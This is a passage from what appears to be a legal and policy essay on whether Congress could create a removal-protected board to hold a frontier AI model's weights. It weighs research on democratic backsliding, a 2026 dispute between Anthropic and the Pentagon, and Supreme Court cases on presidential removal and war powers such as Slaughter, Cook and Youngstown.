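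*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) counts 59 episodes of sustained and substantial democratic decline since the end of the Cold War. An earlier version, *Deterring Dictatorship* (2020), puts the number of democracies lost at 36. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) cites the same team's finding that democracies survived fewer than a quarter of the backsliding episodes between 1900 and 2019.

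These figures make the state of democracy worldwide sound worse than it is. Kaufman (2025) cites research by Daniel Treisman showing that the share of liberal democracies has fallen from 24 to 19 per cent since 2010, but that the share of all democracies remains close to its record high. Kaufman adds that many more episodes of backsliding stop short of outright collapse than end in it. The estimated chance that a democracy survives backsliding therefore depends heavily on how serious a decline must be before researchers count it. None of these figures is an estimate of the risk in the United States.

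Boese and colleagues found that constraints on the executive were associated with a lower risk of democratic decline. Once decline had begun, democracies were more likely to survive if they had durable judicial constraints, a long democratic history and more democratic neighbours. The study used a selection model, which estimates what predicts decline and then collapse, and adjusts for countries already in decline not being a random sample. These findings are correlations, and some of the effect may run the other way, since leaders with no wish to entrench themselves have less reason to attack the courts.

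Williamson and colleagues studied fewer countries in more detail. They matched each of five democracies that survived an attack from their own leaders with a similar one that did not. One country appears twice, so there are nine cases in all. South Korea and Hungary, for instance, had both been democratic for more than 15 years when their leaders began to undermine democracy, and they scored 0.84 and 0.86 on the same index of electoral democracy. South Korea recovered, but Hungary's democracy broke down in 2018.

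Williamson and colleagues found that in all five countries where democracy survived, the leader had made serious mistakes. These leaders overestimated their popularity, underestimated the institutions that could check them, and lost office through elections or impeachment. The leaders who succeeded had mostly avoided such mistakes or shifted the blame, often by turning the public against a scapegoat. Nine cases can't establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge. But if democracies tend to survive because would-be autocrats blunder, giving them a model that is good at political strategy is dangerous. The danger doesn't depend on robot soldiers, because private advice could alert the President that a court was about to resist or that support was weaker than it looked.

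The evidence is less encouraging on whether a new independent body could restrain a President. Several of the leaders Williamson and colleagues studied packed oversight institutions with loyalists. Labanino and Dobbins, in *There are no independent regulators under populist rule*, report that under populist governments regulatory agencies deal mainly with interest groups close to the ruling parties. The custody board's staggered terms would slow such a takeover but not prevent it.

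The kind of body that holds the weights also matters. According to a comparison of the past 40 years published by Good Authority, dividing power into separate spheres, as federalism does, mostly made no difference to whether democracies survived and did harm after civil wars, while limits on government power, such as independent courts, prevented abuse. By analogy, moving the weights from one office to another may achieve little unless the new office can refuse the President. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recommends a variety of institutions "that cannot all be captured at once". A single board with five seats would provide little of that variety.

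Officials who are legally independent of a President may still lack the courage to resist one. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports from research into attacks on democracy and resistance to them that judges, officials and legislators protect democracy better when public pressure gives them courage and direction. People can gather outside a court to support its judges, but they can't support a custodian whose disputes with the President are secret.

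Insulation may also do harm of its own. In *Policy delegation and democratic backsliding*, Meyerrose argues that domestic institutions too weak to represent citizens or check the executive have opened the way for would-be autocrats, and she links that weakness to the delegation of policy. Her main example is the European Union, which takes over far more decisions than a custodian of one AI model would. Her warning applies more strongly if Congress treats the board as a substitute for its own oversight.

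### Custody, or only use?

A rule against unilateral use would address many of these dangers while leaving the President in control of the model. Congress could, for example, require a second person's consent before anyone uses the model on Americans' private messages. But if the President can fire the custodian at will, the President effectively already has the model, the machines and the engineers, and can break the rule with one order. The rule then depends entirely on later consequences, such as a court ruling, a hearing or a lost election.

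Courts and elections are probably enough to check most misuse. An unlawful search of some people's messages is a serious wrong, but a judge can stop it and voters can punish it. If a capability can help its holder defeat both of these checks, someone other than the President must be physically able to withhold it before the model runs. The case for insulated custody is therefore persuasive for far fewer capabilities than the case against unilateral use. Those few are also the capabilities that custodians could do the most harm with.

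Letting the President use the model freely against foreign enemies and requiring permission only for domestic use would address most of the concern about speed, since attacks on the power grid usually come from abroad. But the same model would be used for both. A flaw it finds in a foreign port's software may also exist in the software of an American election office, and once the President's team knows about the flaw, they can exploit it without the custodian.

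### Would a private company be safer?

The companies that build frontier models already have custody of them, and a President can't dismiss their chief executives. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that protection in early 2026. Anthropic's contracts barred the government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the restrictions lifted, and Anthropic refused.

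The government then designated the company a national-security supply chain risk, a move Duffy calls legally dubious in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) defends the restrictions as essential while the law lacks adequate checks on such uses. The advocacy group was fighting the government's action in court and in Congress, but its point about missing legal checks does not depend on its side in the dispute.

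Meanwhile OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "any lawful purposes". According to a University of Oxford commentary, OpenAI negotiated safeguards that reportedly include limits on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was to reach the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI would place security-cleared engineers inside the department. If so, the government got access while OpenAI kept the weights and had engineers present who might notice misuse. But the contract is secret, and neither company's agreement forbids mass surveillance of foreigners.

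A President also has quieter ways to influence a company. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, soon after President Trump called for its chief executive to resign. *The Shareholder President* warns that a President who can fire the heads of the agencies that regulate such a company can use the stake for personal or political ends. In one example, the President tells the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, to drop an investigation or lose the job. A President could also use this power against a company that refused a request. The article appeared while precedent still protected independent agencies, but *Slaughter* has since made its premise that a President can fire their heads largely true.

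Even a company that does resist has no democratic mandate to make the decision. According to a February 2026 article in Lawfare, both Anthropic and the Pentagon had a point, but a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling military rules by "bilateral haggling", with no democratic input and nothing to make the result last. A new chief executive or a bad financial year could change the company's position. The custody board would at least have a mandate from Congress and terms that outlast one negotiation.

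However, the board would share one of the company's weaknesses. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic's agreement because OpenAI could offer its own models. If the board refused to give the White House team access to its model, the team could likewise go to a rival company with a comparable one, and the board's protection from dismissal would not prevent that.

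## Which officials can Congress still protect from removal?

The custody board can refuse a President only if courts uphold the clause protecting its members from removal, and they probably no longer would. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended such protection for the FTC, whose clause the board's design copies, but preserved it for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Whether Congress can protect a custodian therefore depends on which of these two bodies it resembles, and that depends mostly on the tasks Congress gives it.

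### A century of removal cases

The modern law on removal begins with *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the President to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster, and Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers without asking for it. Myers sued for his lost pay, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the President has general control over the people who execute the laws and may dismiss those for whom he can no longer be responsible. The statute gave the Senate a veto rather than limiting the causes for dismissal, so the case didn't strictly settle whether Congress may impose such limits, though Taft's language suggested that it may not.

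Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled the other way. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the lost pay. The Court unanimously sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. It called the commission's investigations and reports for Congress "quasi-legislative" and its advice to judges on remedies "quasi-judicial", and said that officials who did such work need not answer to the President.

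In *Morrison v. Olson*, which upheld the independent prosecutor's protection in 1988, the Court stopped relying on these labels and asked whether the protection kept the President from doing the job the Constitution assigns. It also remarked in a footnote that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive.

Two later cases narrowed the exception further. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. It held that Congress could not combine these two layers of protection. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By then it recognised only two exceptions to the President's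 removal power, one for expert bodies with several members and one for inferior officers with limited duties. The five-member custody board would have had a fair claim to the exception for expert bodies.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, which left a tie. In March the President fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued. A trial judge ruled for her under *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had finished with it.

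Six justices ruled for the President. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the premise of unitary executive theory that officials use the President's power, not their own. He reasoned that officials who can use that power against the President's wishes are not truly subordinate. On this view, the power to dismiss officials is part of the executive power, so Congress may not limit it.

Roberts then had to show that FTC commissioners use executive power, and he pointed to three things they do:

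- They write rules with the force of law, for example on when a website needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data.
- They investigate businesses and judge them in the commission's own hearings, and a company may face penalties for disobeying the resulting order before any court has looked at it.
- They sue in federal court on behalf of the United States. One such case, against Amazon, ended in a $2.5 billion judgment in 2025.

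The general test he gave is short. An agency exercises executive power when it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties.

Slaughter had proposed a looser test, under which courts would accept any protection Congress could reasonably think necessary. The majority replied that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and most of the Department of Justice. It said that all that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was the point that an agency with no executive power at all need not answer to the President. It overruled anything else that might remain, because the decision's reasoning was poor, later cases contradicted it, and lower courts couldn't tell which agencies it covered. Congress had relied on the decision for 90 years, but the majority did not consider that a legitimate reason to keep it.

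According to a footnote in the opinion, when the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it normally strikes only that clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. Unless Congress had written the law to fall as a whole, the board would keep the weights and the keys, but its members would serve at the President's pleasure. Congress would then have concentrated access to the model in one body and given control of that body to the President, whose power over the model it had meant to limit.

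Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about a similar problem. He thought Congress had given independent agencies sweeping powers to make rules and decide cases quite possibly because it believed no President would control them. The President now has those powers. Congress can delegate a power by simple majority, but taking it back requires a new statute, which needs two-thirds of each house if the President vetoes it. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate. Until they do, a legislator drafting the custody board's statute would be wise to assume that the President will gain and keep every power it grants.

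Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed to the long practice of creating independent agencies, which more than a dozen Presidents had gone along with, and wrote that even the English Crown had to accept Parliament's limits on its power to dismiss. She also argued that the First Congress decided only that the President could dismiss officers without the Senate, not that Congress could never require cause. Her evidence on this last point is good, because she quoted Prakash, whose scholarship the majority relied on, for the view that the 1789 decision did not deny Congress the authority to modify the removal power.

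But even the dissenters might not have voted to uphold the custody board. Sotomayor noted that the courts could still step in if Congress stopped a President from carrying out constitutional functions in areas like war or foreign affairs. A board that can keep a model from the armed forces comes close to that limit, wherever exactly it falls.

### Offices the ruling may not reach

The majority said its decision covered only the FTC and listed some questions it left for later. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion.

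Some bodies that Congress creates have no executive power. Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists, all chartered by Congress. More usefully for AI, he cited an older distinction between suing people, which is executive, and investigating to inform Congress, which may count as helping Congress legislate.

Other bodies do work that has traditionally happened outside the executive branch. The Federal Reserve was the only example he gave.

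The majority also left out of its ruling specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms rather than for life like ordinary federal judges. It said these courts raise a "different set of questions" but did not explain the difference. Sotomayor pressed the majority on this because it had just held that the FTC uses executive power when it judges a case.

The majority did not directly address inferior officers. Older law supports protecting them, because *United States v. Perkins* (1886) allowed Congress to protect an inferior officer whom a department head had appointed. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the new reasoning raises doubts about both these protections and who may dismiss such officers, and it may also apply to the civil service. Madison's chain of dependence extends to the lowest officers, and at oral argument the government did not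 deny that its logic covers inferior ones. An early test concerns two immigration judges whom President Trump moved to fire. According to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*, a federal appeals court was due to consider their case in the autumn of 2026, and the outcome could affect federal workers generally.

*Slaughter* may have made the custody board's chief engineer easier to protect. Protecting both the engineer and the board members from removal would conflict with *Free Enterprise Fund*. With the members serving at will, only the engineer's layer of protection remains, and *Perkins* supports it. An engineer who refused to skip a security check could not be fired immediately for refusing.

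This protection is weak, though, because the engineer takes orders from a board whose members the President can replace. New members could order the engineer to open the vault and treat a refusal as neglect of duty. The engineer would be best protected if the order was plainly illegal, but in a secret programme its legality would often be uncertain.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

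In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud. No President had fired a governor in the institution's 111 years. The statute allows dismissal "for cause", and the government argued that it had cause. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices left her in office while the litigation continues, because the President hadn't told her what the evidence was or given her a proper chance to answer it.

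Thomas argued in dissent that the protection itself was unconstitutional, which the government had never claimed. Roberts, writing for the majority, answered him with a history of American central banking. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, which was partly owned by the government but run by directors who answered to private stockholders. Hamilton had wanted this arrangement because he thought that if politicians ran the bank, even the suspicion of manipulation would weaken its credit. The Second Bank followed in 1816 with similar independence. The Federal Reserve is far more powerful than either, but Roberts saw no reason a central bank should have to keep its original form, provided it follows the founders' principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy.

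Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. *Slaughter* set a categorical rule for agencies that execute the law against private parties. The Federal Reserve does that too, since it regulates banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether history might allow other exceptions. The majority did not answer the second question.

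Her objection is hard to answer. If fining a company is executive work at the FTC, it is at the central bank too, so only the precedent of the early banks can justify treating the two differently. That makes the central bank's exception look narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls it the only exception so far to the general rule for high-level officers, and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers others.

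Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*. A similar exception for AI custody would probably need both their votes and those of all three *Slaughter* dissenters. Kavanaugh explained his vote in *Cook* by citing long practice, the government's concession that the protection was valid, and the economic upheaval that doubt about the central bank could cause. None of these reasons would help a new board that the government was fighting in court.

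Congress may not be able to avoid the problem by giving the model weights to the Federal Reserve, because guarding an AI model has no obvious connection to monetary policy. The Supreme Court seems to have anticipated moves of this kind. It said in a footnote that it was upholding the Federal Reserve with its existing powers, and was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers only remotely connected to monetary policy.

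If a custodian somehow qualified for an exception, its protection under *Cook* would be fairly strong. The Court rejected the government's claim that judges may not review a President's reasons for removing an official. For the Federal Reserve, it said, a valid cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise a President could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and officials would know this when they voted.

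### What has happened to the nuclear and surveillance bodies

The President began dismissing officials before the *Slaughter* ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service, he has dismissed dozens from independent commissions since January 2025. Three bodies deal with subject matter similar to the custody board's, and none of them holds weapons.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes, many of them secret, to see whether they respect people's rights. It can demand documents, write reports and give advice, but it can't stop a programme. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum. They had a weaker claim to protection than FTC commissioners, because the board's statute gives members fixed terms without listing causes for dismissal. Still, the board was about as close to a purely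 advisory body as security agencies get, and that did not protect its members from removal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, which makes it the best comparison for a board that licenses access to a model. Its members formally have the standard FTC protection, but in June 2025 the President dismissed one of them, the Democrat Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. After the Supreme Court's ruling a year later, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reported critics' warnings that the President could use the decision against the commission. Justice Sotomayor named the commission among the agencies likely to become purely executive. It seems unlikely to be exempt from the ruling, since it makes binding rules and enforces them against private companies.

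The commission has meanwhile been rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order. In a September letter to the commission's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and questioned whether the commission had weighed the combined effect on safety, security and independent oversight. The committee also supported efforts to make regulation more efficient, and its letter did not link the rewriting to the dismissal. But a President who can set a formally independent regulator's agenda by executive order may not need to fire many officials.

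The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is physically the closest of the three to the weapons. It examines safety at the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department builds and maintains nuclear warheads, and makes recommendations that the department may reject. Since it regulates no private party, its members could argue that they exercise no executive power. But they mainly advise the executive branch, and the distinction Roberts mentioned covers investigators who help Congress. Sotomayor expected the ruling to apply even to the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. She had an interest in stressing how widely the ruling might do damage, but the majority gave such bodies no assurance that they would be spared.

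### Sorting the custody board's tasks

The Supreme Court looked at what FTC commissioners do, so anyone designing a custodian can apply the same test to each task it might perform. The ratings below are estimates because no court has ruled on an AI custodian.

| Task | Closest point in the cases | Would removal protection survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Suing companies that break the access rules | Lawsuits are at the core of executive power | Almost certainly not |
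| Issuing binding rules on security or access | The FTC's rule-making | Almost certainly not |
| Licensing access, case by case | The FTC's in-house decisions about companies | Very unlikely |
| Storing the weights | None directly | Unlikely, but open |
| Auditing use and reporting to Congress | Investigations that help Congress legislate | Perhaps, if the auditor can't give orders |
| Advising | Offices without executive power | Probably, if the advice goes to Congress |

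The custody board's main job is licensing. When it tells the company that it may not run its own model for a new customer, it applies a statute to a private party, which is almost word for word how the majority defined executive power. Congress could confine the board to requests from government agencies so that it no longer applied the statute to private parties, but that would probably make the board's protection from removal even harder to defend. The board would then decide which tools the President's own departments may use, and the majority said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not impose them on the President.

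Congress might have more success protecting judges on a specialised court than members of a board, if the court only decided disputes between the company and the government about access. The judges could cite the question that the majority left open about the Tax Court. But they wouldn't have custody of the systems, and someone the President can dismiss would still have to carry out their rulings.

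An official who only stores the model weights is the hard case. Someone who keeps hard drives in a vault and hands them over on request exercises no more governmental power than a warehouse operator, particularly if the company deposited them voluntarily, so Congress could perhaps protect that person from removal. But a keeper who must hand over the weights on request offers no safeguard. If the statute lets the keeper refuse, someone has to decide which requests are lawful, and that decision looks like executing the law. Custody also looks like executing the law if the statute forces the company to deposit the weights.

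Congress has a better chance of protecting an auditor from removal. The auditor could send a log of the model's use to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, so a President who wanted to search opponents' messages would know that members of Congress might find out. The auditor couldn't stop the search, though, and each power to compel cooperation or punish people for refusing it would weaken the legal case for protecting the auditor.

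Congress should also keep the auditor separate from the licensor. Sotomayor suggested that if the FTC had acquired too much power, the Court could remove the excess powers and leave the commissioners' protection in place. The majority instead left the powers in place and removed the protection. Under that approach, a single executive task could end a whole body's independence, so an auditor who shared an office with the licensing staff might lose protection because of their work.

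The table starts with tasks that let an official block a President and ends with tasks that let an official only embarrass one. The chance of protection from removal rises down the table because the power to issue a binding refusal to the government or a company is close to what the majority means by executive power. A custodian whose members the law protects from removal will therefore probably lack that power.

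### A tradition of independent custody of arms?

Under current law, the only remaining way to protect the custody board's members from removal is a separate exception, like the central bank's. This would require evidence that the founding generation deliberately kept dangerous weapons away from the President's subordinates. There would have to be some precedent, but it wouldn't have to match exactly, since Roberts accepted a central bank that had grown well beyond its predecessors.

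Most of the evidence weighs against protecting custodians from removal. When the First Congress created the Department of War in 1789, it followed the approach it had just taken for the Department of Foreign Affairs. The Foreign Affairs law said who would take charge of the department's books and records whenever the President removed its head. Congress therefore assumed that the President could dismiss the official who kept them. The national arsenals that Congress authorised in 1794 also came under the War Department.

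During the Revolution, the Continental Congress managed military business through multimember boards. George Washington complained that they were inherently slow and that neglect went unpunished. The Supreme Court cited his complaints in *Slaughter* to explain why the framers wanted a single executive. A lawyer who used those boards as a model for AI custody would be relying on an arrangement the framers had abandoned.

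Sotomayor's dissent also cites no independent body that kept arms, although such an example would have helped her argument. The early independent bodies she cites all dealt with money. They settled the states' war debts, managed the national debt, supervised the mint and ran the national banks.

The best argument for a tradition probably comes from the militia. Under the Constitution, the states appoint militia officers and train the men, and the President commands the militia only when it is in federal service. The Constitution also forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The founders plainly worried about one person controlling all the country's armed force, and they responded by dividing it between governments and making the army depend on regular votes in Congress. By analogy, a state government might hold one of the keys to a model, or Congress might have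 to renew the custodian's funding every two years. Neither analogy supports a federal board whose members the President can't dismiss.

Later history won't supply the missing precedent. The obvious example of civilian custody of weapons, the Atomic Energy Commission, dates from 1946, and the *Slaughter* majority gave almost no weight even to a practice that began in 1887.

Defenders of the board could still borrow Hamilton's reasoning about banks. He thought a bank needed independence because suspicion alone would ruin it, and suspicion could also damage a custodian of AI systems. Companies will hesitate to deposit their weights, and opposition politicians will suspect abuse, if they know the President can replace the custodian overnight. This is a sensible policy argument, but to make it a legal one, the board's defenders would have to overcome the Constitution's different treatment of money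 and arms. It gives Congress the power to coin money and makes the President commander in chief.

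## What do the commander-in-chief and foreign-affairs powers add?

Even the lawyers defending the FTC's independence in *Trump v. Slaughter* accepted that some presidential powers are preclusive, meaning that Congress may not restrict them. In *Brief for Respondent Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Crowell, Clarick and colleagues (2025) conceded that Congress could not make the President exercise the commander-in-chief, treaty-making or criminal-prosecution powers through a multimember agency whose members are protected from removal.

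They relied partly on *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Constitution leaves certain political powers to the President's discretion, and that officers who help with them must do exactly what the President wants. They distinguished the FTC because it made economic policy, over which Congress also has authority. They added that Congress had never tried to give a preclusive power to a multimember agency. The civilian commission that took charge of atomic bombs in 1946 may be a counterexample, depending on whether holding a bomb counts as commanding it.

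The justices tested the concession at oral argument in December 2025. Justice Kavanaugh asked whether Congress could turn whole departments into commissions with protected members. According to the Supreme Court's transcript, Slaughter's lawyer, Amit Agarwal, replied that Congress could not do this to State, Justice, Defense and probably Homeland Security. He thought that most other departments also had some preclusive powers, including some over national security and foreign relations, but that Congress could perhaps remove those powers and give the rest to a commission. Justice Gorsuch asked how much preclusive power would make an agency's protection unconstitutional, and whether a "mere scintilla" would be enough. Agarwal said that one such power held by one protected principal officer would cause a constitutional problem.

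Justice Barrett pointed out that the FTC can make agreements with foreign governments. Agarwal answered that the Secretary of State, whom the President can dismiss, has to approve each one. On his view, then, a protected body may prepare a decision that belongs to the President as long as a dismissible official makes it.

Gorsuch doubted that anyone could draw the line. He asked why a decision to prosecute a crime should belong to the President alone when a decision to sue a company for a large fine does not. The law firm Covington wrote afterwards that several justices disliked what the concession implied. The government's argument did not depend on such a line. *Brief for petitioners* (2025), its main filing, argued that the power to remove executive officers is itself preclusive. Solicitor General Sauer (2025) added in *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that this power covers officers who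 have no preclusive powers of their own. The Supreme Court majority agreed, saying that removal is as far outside Congress's control as pardons, vetoes and the recognition of foreign governments.

A concession by one side's lawyers does not bind anyone in later cases, and these lawyers had a tactical reason to make this one, since it let them reassure the justices that the Pentagon was safe. Still, it suggests that a board with military command would remain legally vulnerable even if a future Supreme Court overruled *Slaughter* and restored the FTC's protection.

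Besides letting the President fire people, preclusive powers override statutes that restrict what the President can order. Suppose the President can dismiss a weapon's custodian at will, but a statute forbids anyone to release the weapon for a certain purpose. The statute prevails over an ordinary presidential power. But if the power to use the weapon is preclusive, it overrides the statute, and the custodian has no lawful ground for refusing to release the weapon.

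### The steel seizure

The leading case on Presidents who act without Congress began with a labour dispute. On 8 April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steelworkers' union was due to strike within hours. No statute authorised the seizure. In 1947, while writing a major labour law, Congress had considered giving Presidents the power to seize plants and had decided against it.

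The government argued that a stoppage would endanger the soldiers, and relied in part on Truman's powers as commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that those powers do not extend to seizing private property to keep a labour dispute from halting production. Truman returned the mills, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

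Lawyers now use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion more than Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

- When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the President has all the power the Constitution gives the President plus whatever Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
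- When the President acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". The President can then win only if the Constitution gives the power to the President and leaves Congress unable to act on the subject.

Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its lowest ebb. He called a president's claim to override Congress "conclusive and preclusive", and said courts must examine it with caution because the balance of the constitutional system is at stake.

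Jackson's example of a President who had lost at the "lowest ebb" of his power, when acting against the will of Congress, was Franklin Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor*. Slaughter's lawyers and the dissenters emphasized this example because it showed that the most respected opinion on presidential power treated removal as something Congress could limit. The *Slaughter* majority rejected the rule behind the example but still cited *Youngstown* as proof that the President is not all-powerful. Jackson's method still applies, but the President now has more powers that Congress cannot override than Jackson thought.

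Jackson also wrote that Congress cannot take command of the army and navy away from the President, but that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". He added that Congress's power to make rules for the forces might "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions", and nobody has established that extent in the more than seventy years since.

### Foreign affairs and secrets

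Presidents who want more power than *Youngstown* allows usually cite an older case, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936). In May 1934 Congress authorised the President to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other. Roosevelt imposed the ban, and prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell 15 machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had delegated too much of its power to the President. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress can delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home.

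That would have been enough to decide the case, but Justice George Sutherland went much further. He wrote that power over foreign affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the American nation and did not depend on the Constitution, and that the President is the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

Critics have attacked both claims. The historian Charles Lofgren found little support for Sutherland's account of how the power passed from the Crown. Louis Fisher, a specialist on the separation of powers, traced the "sole organ" phrase to John Marshall's 1800 speech in the House of Representatives. Marshall was defending President John Adams for handing a fugitive to Britain as a treaty required, so he was describing a President who carries out the law and speaks for the country abroad, not one who makes foreign policy against the wishes of Congress.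 Jackson made the simplest criticism in *Youngstown* when he pointed out that Roosevelt had acted with Congress's permission, so the case didn't test what a President can do without it.

The Supreme Court let a President override Congress in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem to American parents, and a statute entitled him to have "Israel" recorded as his place of birth in his passport. The State Department refused because successive Presidents had declined to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the President may recognise foreign states and their territory, and that Congress could not make the President contradict the President's position on recognition in an official document. It cited the President's constitutional role in receiving ambassadors and the country's need to speak with one voice on recognition.

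The ruling in *Zivotofsky* is narrow. The Court declined to adopt the government's broader argument, based on *Curtiss-Wright*, that the President has exclusive power over diplomacy in general. It also noted that recognition means little without an ambassador, trade and treaties, which all require action by Congress or the Senate. Chief Justice Roberts still dissented, objecting that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. Eleven years later, he cited *Zivotofsky* in his majority opinion in *Slaughter* to explain why Congress can't restrict the removal power.

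*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is probably more useful to a President facing an unwelcome custodian. Thomas Egan lost his labouring job at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny the clearance. It said that the President's authority to control access to national-security information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on a statute.

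A President who can deny clearances could leave a custodian in office and still keep that person from reading the evidence needed for a decision. But the Court wrote in *Egan* that judges have been reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress can regulate access to secrets if it does so clearly. *Egan* interpreted a statute on civil-service appeals, and the Court did not have to consider a President who defied a statute.

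In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court based a rule of criminal law on the "conclusive and preclusive" presidential power that Jackson had warned about. Prosecutors had charged Donald Trump over his efforts to stay in office after the 2020 election. The Court held, six to three, that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that belong to the President alone, and at least a presumption of immunity for other official acts. It listed pardoning, recognizing foreign countries and removing executive officials as examples of exclusive powers, and it put Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials about investigations in the same category. It mentioned commanding the armed forces as one of the President's duties but did not say how far Congress may regulate it.

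The decision gave immunity to the President but did not extend it to officers who carry out the President's orders, and such officers have sometimes been held liable for obeying.

### What the Constitution gives Congress

Article II makes the President commander in chief of the army and navy but does not list the powers that come with that role. Article I describes Congress's powers in much more detail. Congress can declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, and make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of both forces. It can also make rules about enemy property captured on land and sea, and no money may leave the Treasury without its approval. Article IV lets Congress make rules for property that belongs to the United States, which on its face covers every weapon the government owns.

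The Supreme Court enforced one of these statutes against a naval officer in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorised the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The Adams administration instructed captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well, since crews could easily lie about their destination. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from a French port in the Caribbean. The ship turned out to be Danish, and its owners sued him.

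Marshall, by then Chief Justice, admitted he had at first been inclined to excuse Little because he had followed orders. He also thought the President, as commander in chief, might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing. But Congress had specified which ships the Navy could seize, and the President's instructions could not make an unlawful seizure lawful, so Little had to pay damages himself.

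Two centuries later the Court reached a similar result in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). President George W. Bush had set up military commissions to try Guantánamo Bay prisoners such as Salim Hamdan, a former driver for Osama bin Laden, under rules that could exclude a defendant from parts of his own trial. Congress had required military commissions to follow court-martial procedures as far as practicable, and the Court held, five to three, that Bush's commissions did not. It added that whatever the President could do if Congress were silent, he could not disregard limits Congress had set in a proper use of its own war powers.

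Both cases strongly support the view that Congress can make rules about how a President uses force, but neither involved a statute that gave command to somebody else. In *Hamdan* the Court also quoted an 1866 opinion in which Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress "cannot direct the conduct of campaigns". If that is right, there are some military decisions Congress cannot control, but the Court did not say which.

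### How much of war belongs to the President alone?

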